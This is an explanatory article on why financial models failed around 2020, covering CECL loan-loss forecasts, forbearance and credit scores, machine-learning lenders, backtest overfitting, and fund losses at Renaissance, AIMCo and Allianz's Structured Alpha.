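Suppose a bank has $1 billion of car loans with three years left to run. Ignoring repayments, it loses 1 percent of that in an ordinary year and 2 percent in a year of high unemployment. Under the old rule, it might have held about one year's losses, or $10 million. Under CECL, it holds three years' losses, or $30 million. If its economists now forecast two years of high unemployment followed by an ordinary one, the reserve rises to $50 million that day, before any borrower has missed a payment. If those two years turn out to be ordinary, the bank releases the extra $20 million.

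*Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) compares banks that switched to CECL in 2020 with banks that had not yet switched. The switch raised reserves by about 30 percent on average. During the pandemic, reserves at the CECL banks rose faster and reached a much higher peak, in the second quarter of 2020. Both groups raised their reserves while charge-offs fell, which opened an unprecedented gap between reserves and charge-offs. In the previous crisis, charge-offs had risen first and reserves did not peak until early 2010.

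Reserving too much is less dangerous to a bank than reserving too little, but it lowers reported profit and may discourage lending. Canals-Cerdá cites research that found no significant evidence that CECL directly affected lending in the pandemic, but government support and temporary regulatory relief make that period a poor test.

### Right about unemployment, wrong about defaults

Canals-Cerdá writes a loss forecast k periods ahead as

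y_k = ψ_k(s, m_k) + ε_k

where y_k is the loss, s describes the loans, m_k is the path of the economy and ε_k is chance. As with house prices before 2007, a bank can get either the scenario, m_k, or the relation, ψ_k, wrong.

Both mistakes were large in 2020. In a long-running survey of professional forecasters, the error in predicting unemployment one year ahead reached 9 percentage points, compared with a previous record of 4 points in 2007 to 2009. The relation failed because the true one included a further term:

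y_k = Φ_k(s, m_k, g_k) + ε_k

Here g_k is government assistance, such as cash payments, larger unemployment benefits and permission to postpone loan payments. No bank could have estimated its effect beforehand, because earlier data contained nothing like it. The assistance also depends on m_k, because governments give more aid when the outlook is worse.

The two mistakes partly offset each other. Missing the rise in unemployment would, by itself, have led forecasters to predict too few defaults, so a bank that foresaw unemployment perfectly would have forecast defaults less accurately.

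Canals-Cerdá showed this with car loans from banks and credit unions, using the credit records of a 5 percent sample of Americans. A decision tree sorted the loans into eight groups by credit score and loan size. A statistical model for each group then predicted defaults within nine quarters from unemployment in the borrower's state and its change over six months. All the tests used unemployment as it actually turned out.

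A model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2005 worked well in good times but predicted far too few defaults in the recession that began in 2007. Adding loans from 2006 and 2007 greatly improved its predictions. A model fitted to loans from 2001 to 2017 was reasonably accurate up to the 2018 cohort, but it predicted a sharp rise in defaults for later cohorts that never happened.

Two alternatives predicted much more accurately in the pandemic, and their predictions were almost identical. One was the same model refitted with loans up to 2020. The other used data only up to 2017 but left out economic variables and relied on the borrowers' characteristics.

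The experiment shows that refitting on new data can repair such a model, but it doesn't show how soon a lender could have done this. No lender could have achieved the full gain in time, because the 2020 loans did not have nine quarters of results until 2022 or later. In 2020, a lender would have had only a few months of incomplete results. The experiment was also not an out-of-time test.

The model without economic variables passed a real out-of-time test, but the previous crisis gave lenders no reason to prefer it in 2020. Canals-Cerdá ran a similar comparison on charge-offs at the 100 largest card-issuing banks. The version that included unemployment responded faster to the recession of 2007 to 2009, while the version that used only recent late payments and charge-offs did much better in the pandemic. A bank that runs both will see when they disagree, but must still decide which to use.

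A lender that compared payments in each group of loans with the forecast every month might have noticed a problem before it was obvious in the total. In the pandemic, defaults fell most among the riskiest borrowers, probably because government support helped them most, though the model's error was proportionally largest among the safest borrowers. In the earlier recession, defaults had risen sooner among the riskiest groups. Checking how well the eight groups ranked borrowers would have revealed little, since the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 for every cohort from 2001 to 2020.

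Before the pandemic, a bank could have exposed part of the weakness by entering an unemployment rate well outside the range of its data to see how its model behaved. State rates were mostly between 6 and 12 percent from 2009 to 2011, but Nevada's reached 28.5 percent in April 2020. No test on past data could have shown how much of the lost income the government would replace.

### Unemployment as a stand-in for income

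Banks' credit card loss models failed in much the same way, making large errors, especially in 2020. Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, built models of the kind large banks typically used, based on monthly account data from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018, and ran them on 2019 to 2021. The study found that adding measures of the economy other than the job market, and making the models respond to lasting changes instead of temporary swings, significantly reduced their errors.

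One simple way to do the second is to average the unemployment rate over time. If unemployment is 4 percent for nine months and 14 percent for the next three, the latest figure is 14 percent but the 12-month average is 6.5 percent. Averaging also delays the response to a real recession, as a long window does in VaR. Sengupta and Wheeler nevertheless report no significant loss of accuracy before the pandemic, including in 2007 to 2009.

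deRitis (2020), in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, explains why other economic measures help. Borrowers stop paying when they lose income, and unemployment had been a good proxy for lost income because the two usually went together. In 2020, they came apart. Many households' incomes rose even as unemployment soared, because of stimulus checks and larger benefits. A model that used income would have had a better chance, although income figures arrive late and different sources define income differently.

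A careful reviewer could have questioned the proxy before 2020, so this part of the failure was avoidable in principle. The two repairs are less certain to work next time, because Sengupta and Wheeler chose them after seeing what went wrong and have only one such episode to test them on. Their belief that the repaired models will perform better in unfamiliar recessions is reasonable but needs testing on a later crisis.

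### Manual overrides

In 2020, banks changed their forecasts by hand because they could not wait for new models. According to a report that Canals-Cerdá cites, validating a US bank's most important models takes 12 weeks on average, and the people who do it have less time in a crisis.

deRitis describes three ways to do so. A bank can run the model as it is and adjust the result. It can change an input, for example by replacing the official unemployment rate with a lower "effective" rate that allows for benefits. Or, if it trusts the forecasts for the first and third quarters but not the second, it can draw a line between them.

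Suppose the model forecasts losses of $500 million, the staff cut this to $300 million, and actual losses are $150 million. If the bank saved both figures, a reviewer can see that the model's forecast was $350 million too high and that the staff removed $200 million of the error. If the staff instead lowered the unemployment input until the model produced $300 million, the bank may have only the final figure, and nobody can separate the model's error from theirs. deRitis expects auditors to object more to altered inputs than to an openly documented adjustment to the model's result.

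The overrides let banks keep publishing accounts when their models produced implausible results, and factor in relief programs that the models did not include. But staff had to guess how long the relief would last and whether it would prevent losses or only delay them. Canals-Cerdá read the reports of ten large banks and found that the banks were generally cautious and often did not count the full benefit of the relief. Even with overrides, reserves turned out far too high. Canals-Cerdá does not compare the forecasts before and after adjustment, so it is unclear how much the overrides improved accuracy.

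The overrides also made the forecasts harder to test. A backtest needs a fixed rule, but the committees making overrides in April 2020 used judgment. Their members can't reliably say what they would have decided in 2008, because they know how 2008 turned out. A bank can only record each override with its reasons and compare it with the outcome later, which yields very few observations per crisis.

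### When missed payments stopped counting

The CARES Act, the main US relief law of March 2020, let borrowers with federally backed mortgages postpone payments for up to a year (forbearance). Payments on student loans held by the Department of Education stopped automatically. Many lenders voluntarily offered similar relief on car loans and cards. Lenders can normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the law required them to report it as current if the borrower had been up to date when the relief began. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) add in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that at least some loans already overdue also seem to have become current.

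Credit scores, which depend heavily on payment history, rose during a severe recession. Goodman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think forbearance was largely responsible. The lowest scores rose most, starting soon after forbearance began. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, recorded delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two types of loan for which forbearance was mandatory.

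In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a Boston Fed paper, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) attribute the rise in household credit scores mainly to lower card balances relative to card limits. The average household score in their data had been stable at about 712, then rose seven points between March and September 2020. A fall of ten percentage points in the ratio of balances to limits was associated with a rise of about nine points in the score. They roughly estimate that lower card use explains about 30 percent of the increase for the lowest tenth of households and 40 to 45 percent for the others.

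They then estimated the effect of forbearance. In 2019, missing a quarter's mortgage payments cost a household between 11 and 14 points. In 2020, it cost those in forbearance about one point. The protection was large, but fewer than 2 percent of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. The average score rose 4.4 points from March to June. Without the protection, it would have risen by

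4.4 − 13 × 0.02 = 4.14 points

so forbearance explains about 6 percent of the increase.

The calculation probably understates the role of forbearance, especially for borrowers with low scores. It leaves out student loans, where the relief was automatic. It also covers only households that were up to date on their mortgages in early 2020, so it misses any whose score rose because an overdue loan became current. Goodman and colleagues include both groups but don't estimate how many points forbearance added. The Boston paper has the better evidence about the average household, but forbearance may well have mattered more for borrowers with low scores, for whom a few points can determine whether a lender approves a loan.

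Both papers warn that credit scores had become a less reliable guide to risk for borrowers in forbearance. Lower card balances were a real improvement, but balances could rise again when support ended and spending resumed.

Forbearance also affected the outcomes that a backtest relies on. Suppose a model predicts 60 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, and the records show 20 defaults and another 50 borrowers who stopped paying in forbearance. The records do not show how many of those 50 would otherwise have defaulted. If none would have, the model predicted three times as many defaults as it should have, and if all would have, it predicted 14 percent too few.

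In the mortgage data of *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), 0.68 percent of the 2020 loans and 1.00 percent of the 2021 loans defaulted, close to the 0.83 to 0.89 percent for the loans used to build the model. The paper cautions that its measure of default no longer meant the same thing, so these rates may make the period look calmer than it was. Of the loans from the first quarter of 2020, 7.2 percent carried codes for forbearance or similar arrangements.

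A statistical test can detect that outcomes have changed without explaining why. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) applied one to Brazilian credit data. From February 2020, changes in outcomes made up more of the total change in the data, and changes in borrowers' characteristics made up less. The paper suggests that relief from banks and credit bureaus was the cause, but calls this speculation. A lender would have to check how its staff recorded postponed payments to confirm this.

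### Loans made on raised scores

Demand for credit recovered from mid-2021, as many relief programs ended and inflation began to rise. According to Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study*, lenders issued 58.8 percent more credit cards in 2022 than in 2020. These new accounts went bad unusually fast, as CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* (the CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator) found:

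| Year the card was issued | Time until about 8 percent were delinquent |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 4 years |
| 2020 | 3 years |
| 2021 | just over 2 years |
| 2022 | under 2 years |

One explanation for the extra defaults is that lenders knowingly took more risk. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that people who opened cards in 2021 and 2022 had lower credit scores than people who opened them shortly before the pandemic. An accurate model would have predicted the extra defaults caused by that change.

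The other explanation is that a given score now meant more risk than before, which a model built on earlier data would miss. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* reports *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that card and personal loans from mid-2021 performed as if the borrowers' scores had been 25 points lower, and car loans as if they had been 10 points lower. Rising prices and interest rates could also have caused this, even if the scores were accurate when lenders approved the loans.

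The timing fits the second explanation. In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) counted people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. This group's share of the population grew most between mid-2021 and late 2022, and card delinquencies began to rise at the end of 2021. The TransUnion study also found that many borrowers who had recently moved into a safer score band were more likely to fall back. This finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have just crossed a threshold are always more likely than others to cross it again. These borrowers need to be compared with people who crossed it before the pandemic.

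VantageScore, which sells credit scores, rejects the idea that higher scores hid risk. Its paper *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* shows that, at each score level, people scored in September 2020 and followed through 2022 defaulted less often than people scored in 2017 or 2018. But government support was in place for much of that period, so the result doesn't show how people who were scored in mid-2021 would repay once support had ended.

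Changes in credit scores also distorted the figures lenders use to monitor loans. Suppose 100 borrowers have low scores and ten of them are behind on payments. If 20 of those who are up to date move to a higher score band, ten of the remaining 80 are behind, and the delinquency rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent although nobody's finances have worsened. Federal Reserve (2024) research found that such moves had an important effect on the delinquency rate of low-score borrowers. According to the same research, a rate corrected for these moves is not the "true" one, because falling behind can itself move borrowers into the low band.

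Late payments can also fall because lenders make fewer risky loans, even if each type of borrower behaves as before. Federal Reserve researchers (2022) found that new car loans to people with credit scores below about 580 stayed depressed into 2021.

### Lenders that used machine learning

Machine learning models had these problems too. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which held about 88 percent of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that around 35 percent of them, or roughly nine banks, said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat et al. think the likely causes were changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, and say that traditional models also needed recalibrating.

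The survey did not measure the size of the errors, and it took place only five months into the pandemic, before the final outcomes of most loans could be known. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks needed to monitor and validate their models more continuously.

Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, tested logistic regression and several machine-learning methods on 591,400 UK loans from 2017 to 2021. Methods that combine many decision trees usually predicted best. Defaults were harder to predict on short loans than on long ones, particularly during the pandemic. Ignoring interest, a £5,000 loan costs about £417 a month over one year but £83 over five. A loss of income after the application, which lenders cannot see when they assess it, therefore puts the short-term borrower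 in trouble sooner.

The most important inputs stayed much the same throughout. Total debt ranked first in three-quarters of the test periods. A lender that monitored only which inputs mattered most would have missed that the model's predictions for short loans were getting worse.

Upstart is the best-documented single case. Its machine-learning model assesses applicants for loans that banks make and often sell to investors. Upstart's *One Year Later*, a report on the first year of the pandemic, said that payment problems on its loans, at their peak, had increased 40 percent less than in the industry. It also said the model's risk tiers were six times as effective as credit score bands at separating borrowers by risk.

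By August 2022, support had ended, defaults had risen, and some of the lenders and investors that funded Upstart's loans had paused or cut back. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Girouard (2022), the chief executive, wrote that the model had "never been more accurate". He based this on its ranking of almost two million loans, in which default rates rose steadily from the safest grade to the riskiest. He attributed the fall in the overall level of defaults in 2020 and its later rise to the start and end of stimulus, and said no one could realistically expect the model to predict such changes.

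Investors lose money when a model gets the level of losses wrong, even if it ranks borrowers well. Girouard expected 12 quarterly cohorts of loans sold to investors to beat their target return and five to miss it. (These add up to 17 cohorts, although the period, 2018 to 2021, has only 16 quarters.) An investor who had bought equally from every cohort could still expect 9.8 percent a year, above a target of about 8 percent, but one who started in late 2021 could not rely on that average.

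Some later results were much worse. Morningstar DBRS (2024), a rating agency, had at first expected losses of 14.65 percent on one pool of Upstart loans, known as 2022-1. By February 2024, losses had reached 21.11 percent with more than a third of the balance still outstanding, and the agency raised its estimate to 33.75 percent. Losses on three pools from 2021 also exceeded its first estimates. These losses show that the good results of the first pandemic year were a poor guide to how loans would perform when borrowers had to repay without support. They do not measure the error of Upstart's model as a whole, because the original forecasts were the agency's, not Upstart's, and investors tended to receive the riskier loans.

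### Pandemic data in later models

Anyone who builds a credit model now has to decide how to handle data from 2020 and 2021. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, reports that most organizations either leave those years out or include them unadjusted, and that model reviewers disagree about which to require.

Breeden proposes a third approach, which splits the risk of default into three parts:

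log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F depends on the loan's age, G on when the lender made it, and H on the calendar month. H captures whatever affected all borrowers at once, such as a recession, stimulus or forbearance, so the modeler does not have to measure each cause. Breeden estimates F and H first, holds them fixed, and then fits the credit score to the remaining differences between borrowers.

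The table shows results for a score fitted to Fannie Mae mortgage data from 2016 and 2017. The Gini coefficient measures how well the score ranks loans by risk. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test period | Gini, no adjustment | Gini, with F and H |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 (fitting data) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2018–2019 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2020–2021 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
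| 2022–2023 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Without the adjustment, ranking power fell sharply in the pandemic and then mostly recovered. A check of ranking would have revealed the problem here, unlike in Canals-Cerdá's car loans. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible machine-learning method, gave nearly the same results as logistic regression.

A lender could not have made the forecast behind the 0.73, because Breeden used the actual value of H in every test period, which a lender learns only afterward. Breeden calls this an "ideal scenario validation". The adjusted model therefore included information about which months were unusual, which may account for much of its advantage. In the calmer test periods, it did no better than the ordinary score.

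Breeden also writes that an adjusted model built on 2020 and 2021 data did better in every period than models built on data from that period, but the logistic regression results contradict this. For 2018 and 2019, for example, the adjusted pandemic model had a Gini of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for an adjusted model built on those two years. Using pandemic data without adjustment weakened ranking only modestly. A score built on those data had a Gini of 0.51 in 2022 and 2023, compared with 0.54 for the score built on 2016 and 2017 data.

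Whether to include data from 2020 and 2021 matters more for models that forecast the number of defaults. A model fitted without those years has no example of unemployment rising while defaults fall, so it may again predict too many defaults if a government replaces lost wages. If the data include those years but no measure of government support, the model may underestimate how much unemployment raises defaults. It would then predict too few defaults in an ordinary recession with less support, as models did in 2007.

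## Trading strategies chosen by backtest, 2010 to 2020

A trading strategy can fail in live use even if markets behave as they did before. If a researcher tests many rules on the same past prices and keeps the one with the best record, that rule may have been lucky and never had an edge. When a strategy disappoints, the cause may be either this or a change in markets. A researcher can guard against lucky rules by testing fewer of them or requiring a better record, but neither step protects a good rule if markets change.

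### The best of many worthless rules

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of many worthless rules should look. A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over y years varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Among N independent rules of this kind, the highest measured ratio is on average about

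(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is 0.577, e is 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

For 45 rules, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. For five years of data, dividing by √5 (2.24) gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.0. With two years of data, seven rules are enough to reach 1.0.

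Researchers can easily try more than 45 rules, since a rule with seven on-off settings has 128 versions. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They tested 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a less than 1 percent chance that its true ratio was below zero. The formula predicts a higher best ratio, about 1.9 over four years, for 8,800 independent rules. But many of the combinations make nearly the same trades, so the search was closer to trying 100 independent rules.

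Holding back some of the data does not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher checks 20 worthless rules on held-out data, with a test that wrongly passes 5 percent of such rules. On average one rule passes, and the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. An investor who sees only the rule that passed cannot tell how many others failed, and Bailey and colleagues write that researchers almost never report that number.

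If a rule's good backtest comes only from selection, its live Sharpe ratio should be about zero before trading costs. The rule can lose money if bad periods tend to follow good ones. For example, the rule with the best record may hold stocks that have just risen for an unusually long time and are about to fall back to normal prices.

### Backtests compared with later results

Quantopian was an online platform where users wrote and backtested trading algorithms. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect backtest could have explained only part of that variation. But the gap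 between backtest and later results was larger when users had run more backtests, which is expected if they chose the best result from many attempts but not if the gap came from a change in market conditions.

Academic studies allow a finer comparison because their data end before they are published. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58 percent a month in the original data. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

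Returns inflated by selection fall as soon as the original data end, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent drop at that point as the most that selection can explain. They attribute the further drop to investors who read the studies and traded on them. Trading volume in the relevant stocks rose after publication, and the returns of published predictors began to move more closely together, a sign of crowding like that of August 2007. Most of these backtests had found a real effect, which then shrank partly because investors learned of it.

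The two causes are hard to separate over longer periods. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the loss of Sharpe ratio grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication. This trend fits both explanations, because later researchers may have searched through more candidate strategies, and investors may have copied their findings faster.

Banks have a stronger motive to choose flattering backtests because they sell the strategies. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies marketed by investment banks, with an average of 10.7 years of backtested results and 4.6 years of live results. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73 percent and that only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*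 gives the median Sharpe ratio as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This suggests that selection inflated the backtests, since a complex strategy has more settings to adjust. The crash of 2008 and 2009 was not the main cause of the losses. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62 percent when the study excluded those years by comparing only the three years before and after launch.

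Even so, the strategies were probably not all worthless. About half of worthless strategies should have a negative Sharpe ratio in live use, but only 65 of the 215, or 30 percent, did. The formula of Bailey and colleagues also implies that a bank would have to try about 13,000 independent worthless rules for the best one to have an expected ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years. Some strategies may have had a small edge, while others may just have held types of investments that did well.

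In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) tried to separate a strategy's own merit from the performance of its type, using 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. Scaled to a volatility of 10 percent a year, the strategies returned an average of 4.1 percent in the year before launch and 1.0 percent in the year after. A strategy that returned ten points more than another before launch earned 1.4 points more afterward. When Liu measured returns against the average of other strategies of the same type, the advantage was 0.3 points. Comparing these two figures may exaggerate the drop, because Liu scaled the returns after launch to 10 percent volatility only in the first calculation.

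Launch timing also seems to matter. Liu ranked the strategies by how well their type had done in the year before launch, relative to its long-run average. After launch, returns rose by about 0.8 points in the lowest-ranked fifth and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two highest-ranked fifths. Backtests of the highest-ranked strategies had correctly measured a good period that did not last. An investor could not have made exactly this ranking at launch, because the long-run average includes later years.

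Liu's regressions support the timing effect less well than the paper suggests. The regression that compares strategies with their peers has a positive coefficient, which by the paper's definitions means that returns fell less after a strong run-up. Liu's proposed discount of five points of yearly return for each standard deviation of run-up also looks too large. The averages of the top and bottom fifths of a normal distribution are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of about five points between them implies a discount of less than two points per standard deviation.

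These studies suggest how to tell why a strategy failed. One that never had an edge should underperform its backtest from the first months of live trading, especially if its designers tried many versions. One that failed because market conditions changed should do well at first, then fail around the same date as similar strategies. A strategy can fail for both reasons, because searching for the best backtest favors rules that suit the conditions of the test period.

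### Renaissance and other funds in 2020

Renaissance Technologies, one of the firms hit in August 2007, had both very good and very bad results in 2020. The table combines figures from Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*, Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) and Institutional Investor's *Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*.

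| Fund | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance Medallion (current and former partners only) | +76% |
| D.E. Shaw Oculus | +23% to October |
| D.E. Shaw Composite | +15% to October |
| Two Sigma Spectrum | +5% to mid-November |
| Average of 480 quantitative hedge funds | −1% to October |
| Renaissance Institutional Equities | −19% |
| Two Sigma absolute-return macro | −23% to October |
| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Global Equities | −31% |
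| Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha | −32% |

The average loss was 1 percent, so quantitative trading did not break down in general. The funds that gained did not necessarily have better backtests, since some of 480 funds would do well by luck.

In a September letter, Renaissance told outside investors that its funds had hedged too little during the March crash and too much during the rebound, because its models had "overcompensated". For example, a fund that was fully invested while the market fell 20 percent, and half invested while it rose 25 percent, would end 10 percent down although the market was back where it started. Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund lost 14 percent in the first quarter, less than the S&P 500. From April to December the index gained 47 percent, while the fund lost about another 6 percent.

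In the same September letter, Renaissance said it was unsurprising that models "trained on historical data" did abnormally well or badly in such an abnormal year. In December, it wrote that, according to its model, a record as long as its own should include some results this bad. Such ordinary bad luck would require no repair, unlike the regime change suggested in September. Yet Renaissance had also told investors that it had assigned more staff to fixing the funds.

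Selection is a weak explanation for the timing, because the Institutional Equities fund did not fail at launch. It had traded since 2005 and earned double-digit returns in most of the decade before 2020. Its average return since 2005 was about 8 percent a year, compared with 9.6 percent for the S&P 500, so the record is not strong evidence of skill either. The fund lost 16 percent in 2008 and another 6 percent in 2009, when the market recovered. Testing the hedging model on those two years might have revealed the same weakness.

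Renaissance could test whether its hedging model or its stock selection caused the loss by recalculating 2020 with the same stocks and a constant hedge. If most of the loss disappeared, the hedging model would be at fault. One Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the outside fund held stocks for six months to a year, while Medallion traded much faster and so adapted sooner. Medallion also borrowed more, which increased its gains in the rebound.

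### Momentum stocks on 9 November 2020

Momentum strategies buy the stocks that have risen most over the past year and short those that have fallen most. By autumn 2020 the winners included technology companies that had profited from lockdowns, and the losers included airlines and hotels. On 9 November, Pfizer announced that its coronavirus vaccine was 90 percent effective, and shares in the losers rose sharply.

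Brown (2020), in *Pfizer Vaccine Announcement Puts Momentum in the ICU*, reports that momentum returns in most regions were seven to ten standard deviations below expectations that day, their worst since at least 1999. The US loss was about twice that of the next-worst day. Cheap stocks gained on the day of the announcement, but a sample portfolio that favored both cheap stocks and momentum stocks still trailed its benchmark by 1.6 percent.

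Researchers had published evidence for momentum in 1993, so it was not a lucky pick from a recent search. In the US, it was ahead for the year until that Monday. It rebounded by Wednesday with its largest gain since June, according to Bloomberg's *Quant Shock That Never Could Happen Hits Wall Street Models*, so it had not stopped working for good. The evidence points to a sudden reversal of the pandemic's effects on stocks. *The value rally that never was* gives a correlation of −66 percent between S&P 500 stocks' returns that day and their returns from 20 February to 30 October.

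One check, MSCI's measure of crowding in momentum, had given a warning. It had been high since early April, according to MSCI's *Are Momentum's Wings Finally Starting to Melt?* (2020). But a fund that acted on it at once would have waited seven months for the reversal.

Investors knew that a vaccine might arrive, so a scenario test would have given a more specific estimate of the possible loss. Suppose the stocks a fund owned had risen 40 percent since February and the stocks it had shorted had fallen 30 percent. If vaccine news reversed a tenth of both moves, the fund would lose about 3 percent on the stocks it owned and 4 percent on those it had shorted. Momentum's historical volatility could not have provided these estimates, because stock returns had not depended on how much lockdowns hurt each company in any earlier year.

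### Selling volatility at AIMCo

AIMCo, which manages pension and other public money for the Canadian province of Alberta, lost C$2.1 billion in 2020 on a strategy called VOLTS, equal to about a sixth of its 2019 investment returns. The strategy used variance swaps, in which the seller receives a fixed amount and pays the square of the market's actual volatility. If the seller receives 400 units (a volatility of 20 percent, squared) and actual volatility is 15 percent, the seller pays 225 and gains 175. If volatility is 80 percent, the seller pays 6,400 and loses 6,000.

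VOLTS began in 2013 with small positions, mostly in simple one-month swaps. According to the AIMCo board's *VOLTS Investment Strategy Review* (2020), the managers added "capped/uncapped" swaps and greatly enlarged the portfolio from January 2018. An investor can build such a trade by selling an uncapped swap and buying one whose payout stops rising at a cap. If the cap is set at a volatility of 50, the two payouts cancel at any level up to 50, and the investor keeps a small price difference, say 20 units. At a volatility of 80, the investor pays 6,400 and receives 2,500, for a net loss of 3,880 after counting the 20 units.

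Over any period in which volatility stayed below 50, a backtest of this trade would show the same gain every time. AIMCo's risk system measured VaR at the 95 percent level, so it did not capture the size of losses in the worst 5 percent of cases. The board says the system would have reported minimal risk. By January 2020, AIMCo's risk staff had modelled the extreme losses and called for more attention to them. The investment team started to cut the positions in early March, when it could no longer do so without considerable loss.

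The live results from 2013 to 2017 came from a different, smaller strategy, so they did not test the later one. The board does not report how many designs the managers tried, so there is no direct evidence that they chose this one for its backtest. The loss happened when it did because of the pandemic, but its size followed from the contracts. The board named October 1987 as an earlier case of volatility like that of 2020. Anyone who calculated the contracts' payout under those conditions could have found the danger in 2018.

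The board blamed insufficient questioning by both investment and risk staff. It ordered stress tests for unlikely scenarios and required new approval whenever a strategy changes. It concluded that the version used after January 2018 would not have passed these checks.

### False risk reports at Structured Alpha

The Structured Alpha funds, run by a US arm of the German insurer Allianz, also traded options and lost heavily in early 2020. Investors had put about $11 billion into them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors US Charged*, the managers had promised particular hedges against a crash. In late 2015, as those hedges became more expensive, the chief investment officer, Gregoire Tournant, secretly began to buy cheaper ones that protected investors much less.

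The managers also altered risk reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaint alleges that in one report they changed the loss shown for a market crash from 42.15 to 4.15 percent. An SEC order records that Tournant pleaded guilty to fraud on 7 June 2024. Markets Media's *Allianz Global Investors US CIO Guilty of Investment Adviser Fraud* quotes the US attorney's statement that Tournant had admitted sending altered reports.

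According to that report, the original calculation showed a clear warning, which the managers hid from investors. A better model would not have helped those investors, because the output they received was false. An investor who backtested the promised hedges would have tested a portfolio the funds did not hold.

Comparing the promised hedges with the actual positions would have exposed the deception even in a calm market. According to the indictment, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Allianz unit to plead guilty, pay billions over hedge fund loss*, no risk or compliance employee at the firm made this comparison. The market crash explains the timing of the losses, but not why investors were so unprepared for them. The fraud does not indicate whether the managers had originally picked the strategy from many backtests.

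### Tests that allow for selection

In walk-forward testing, a researcher repeatedly refits a strategy and tests it on the period that follows. With data from 2010 to 2019, she might fit it to 2010 to 2014 and test it on 2015, then fit it to 2011 to 2015 and test it on 2016, and so on up to a test on 2019. Joining the five test years shows how the strategy would have done if a fund had refitted it every January. This exposes rules whose best settings in one period fail in the next. But if she tests 45 worthless rules this way and keeps the best, the formula again gives an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over the five test years.

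A safer test uses data from after the strategy was fixed. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. Nobody could tune the strategy to those results, but six months is too short to measure a modest edge. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), it takes 43 years of data to be 99.9 percent confident that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is not noise.

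Researchers can instead raise the standard to allow for the number of rules they tried. A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which looks conclusive. If it is the best of 45 rules, it should be compared with 1.0 instead of zero, and it is only 1.1 standard errors above 1.0. The deflated Sharpe ratio makes this correction and allows for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. White's Reality Check resamples the past returns of all the strategies tried to estimate how good the best would look by luck.

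These corrections need a complete count of the trials, including abandoned ones and those of other researchers whose results guided the search. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) gives a formula for the expected drop in Sharpe ratio from backtest to live use, which is larger for strategies that use more signals and smaller when the backtest is longer. None of these methods can show that a real edge is about to end.

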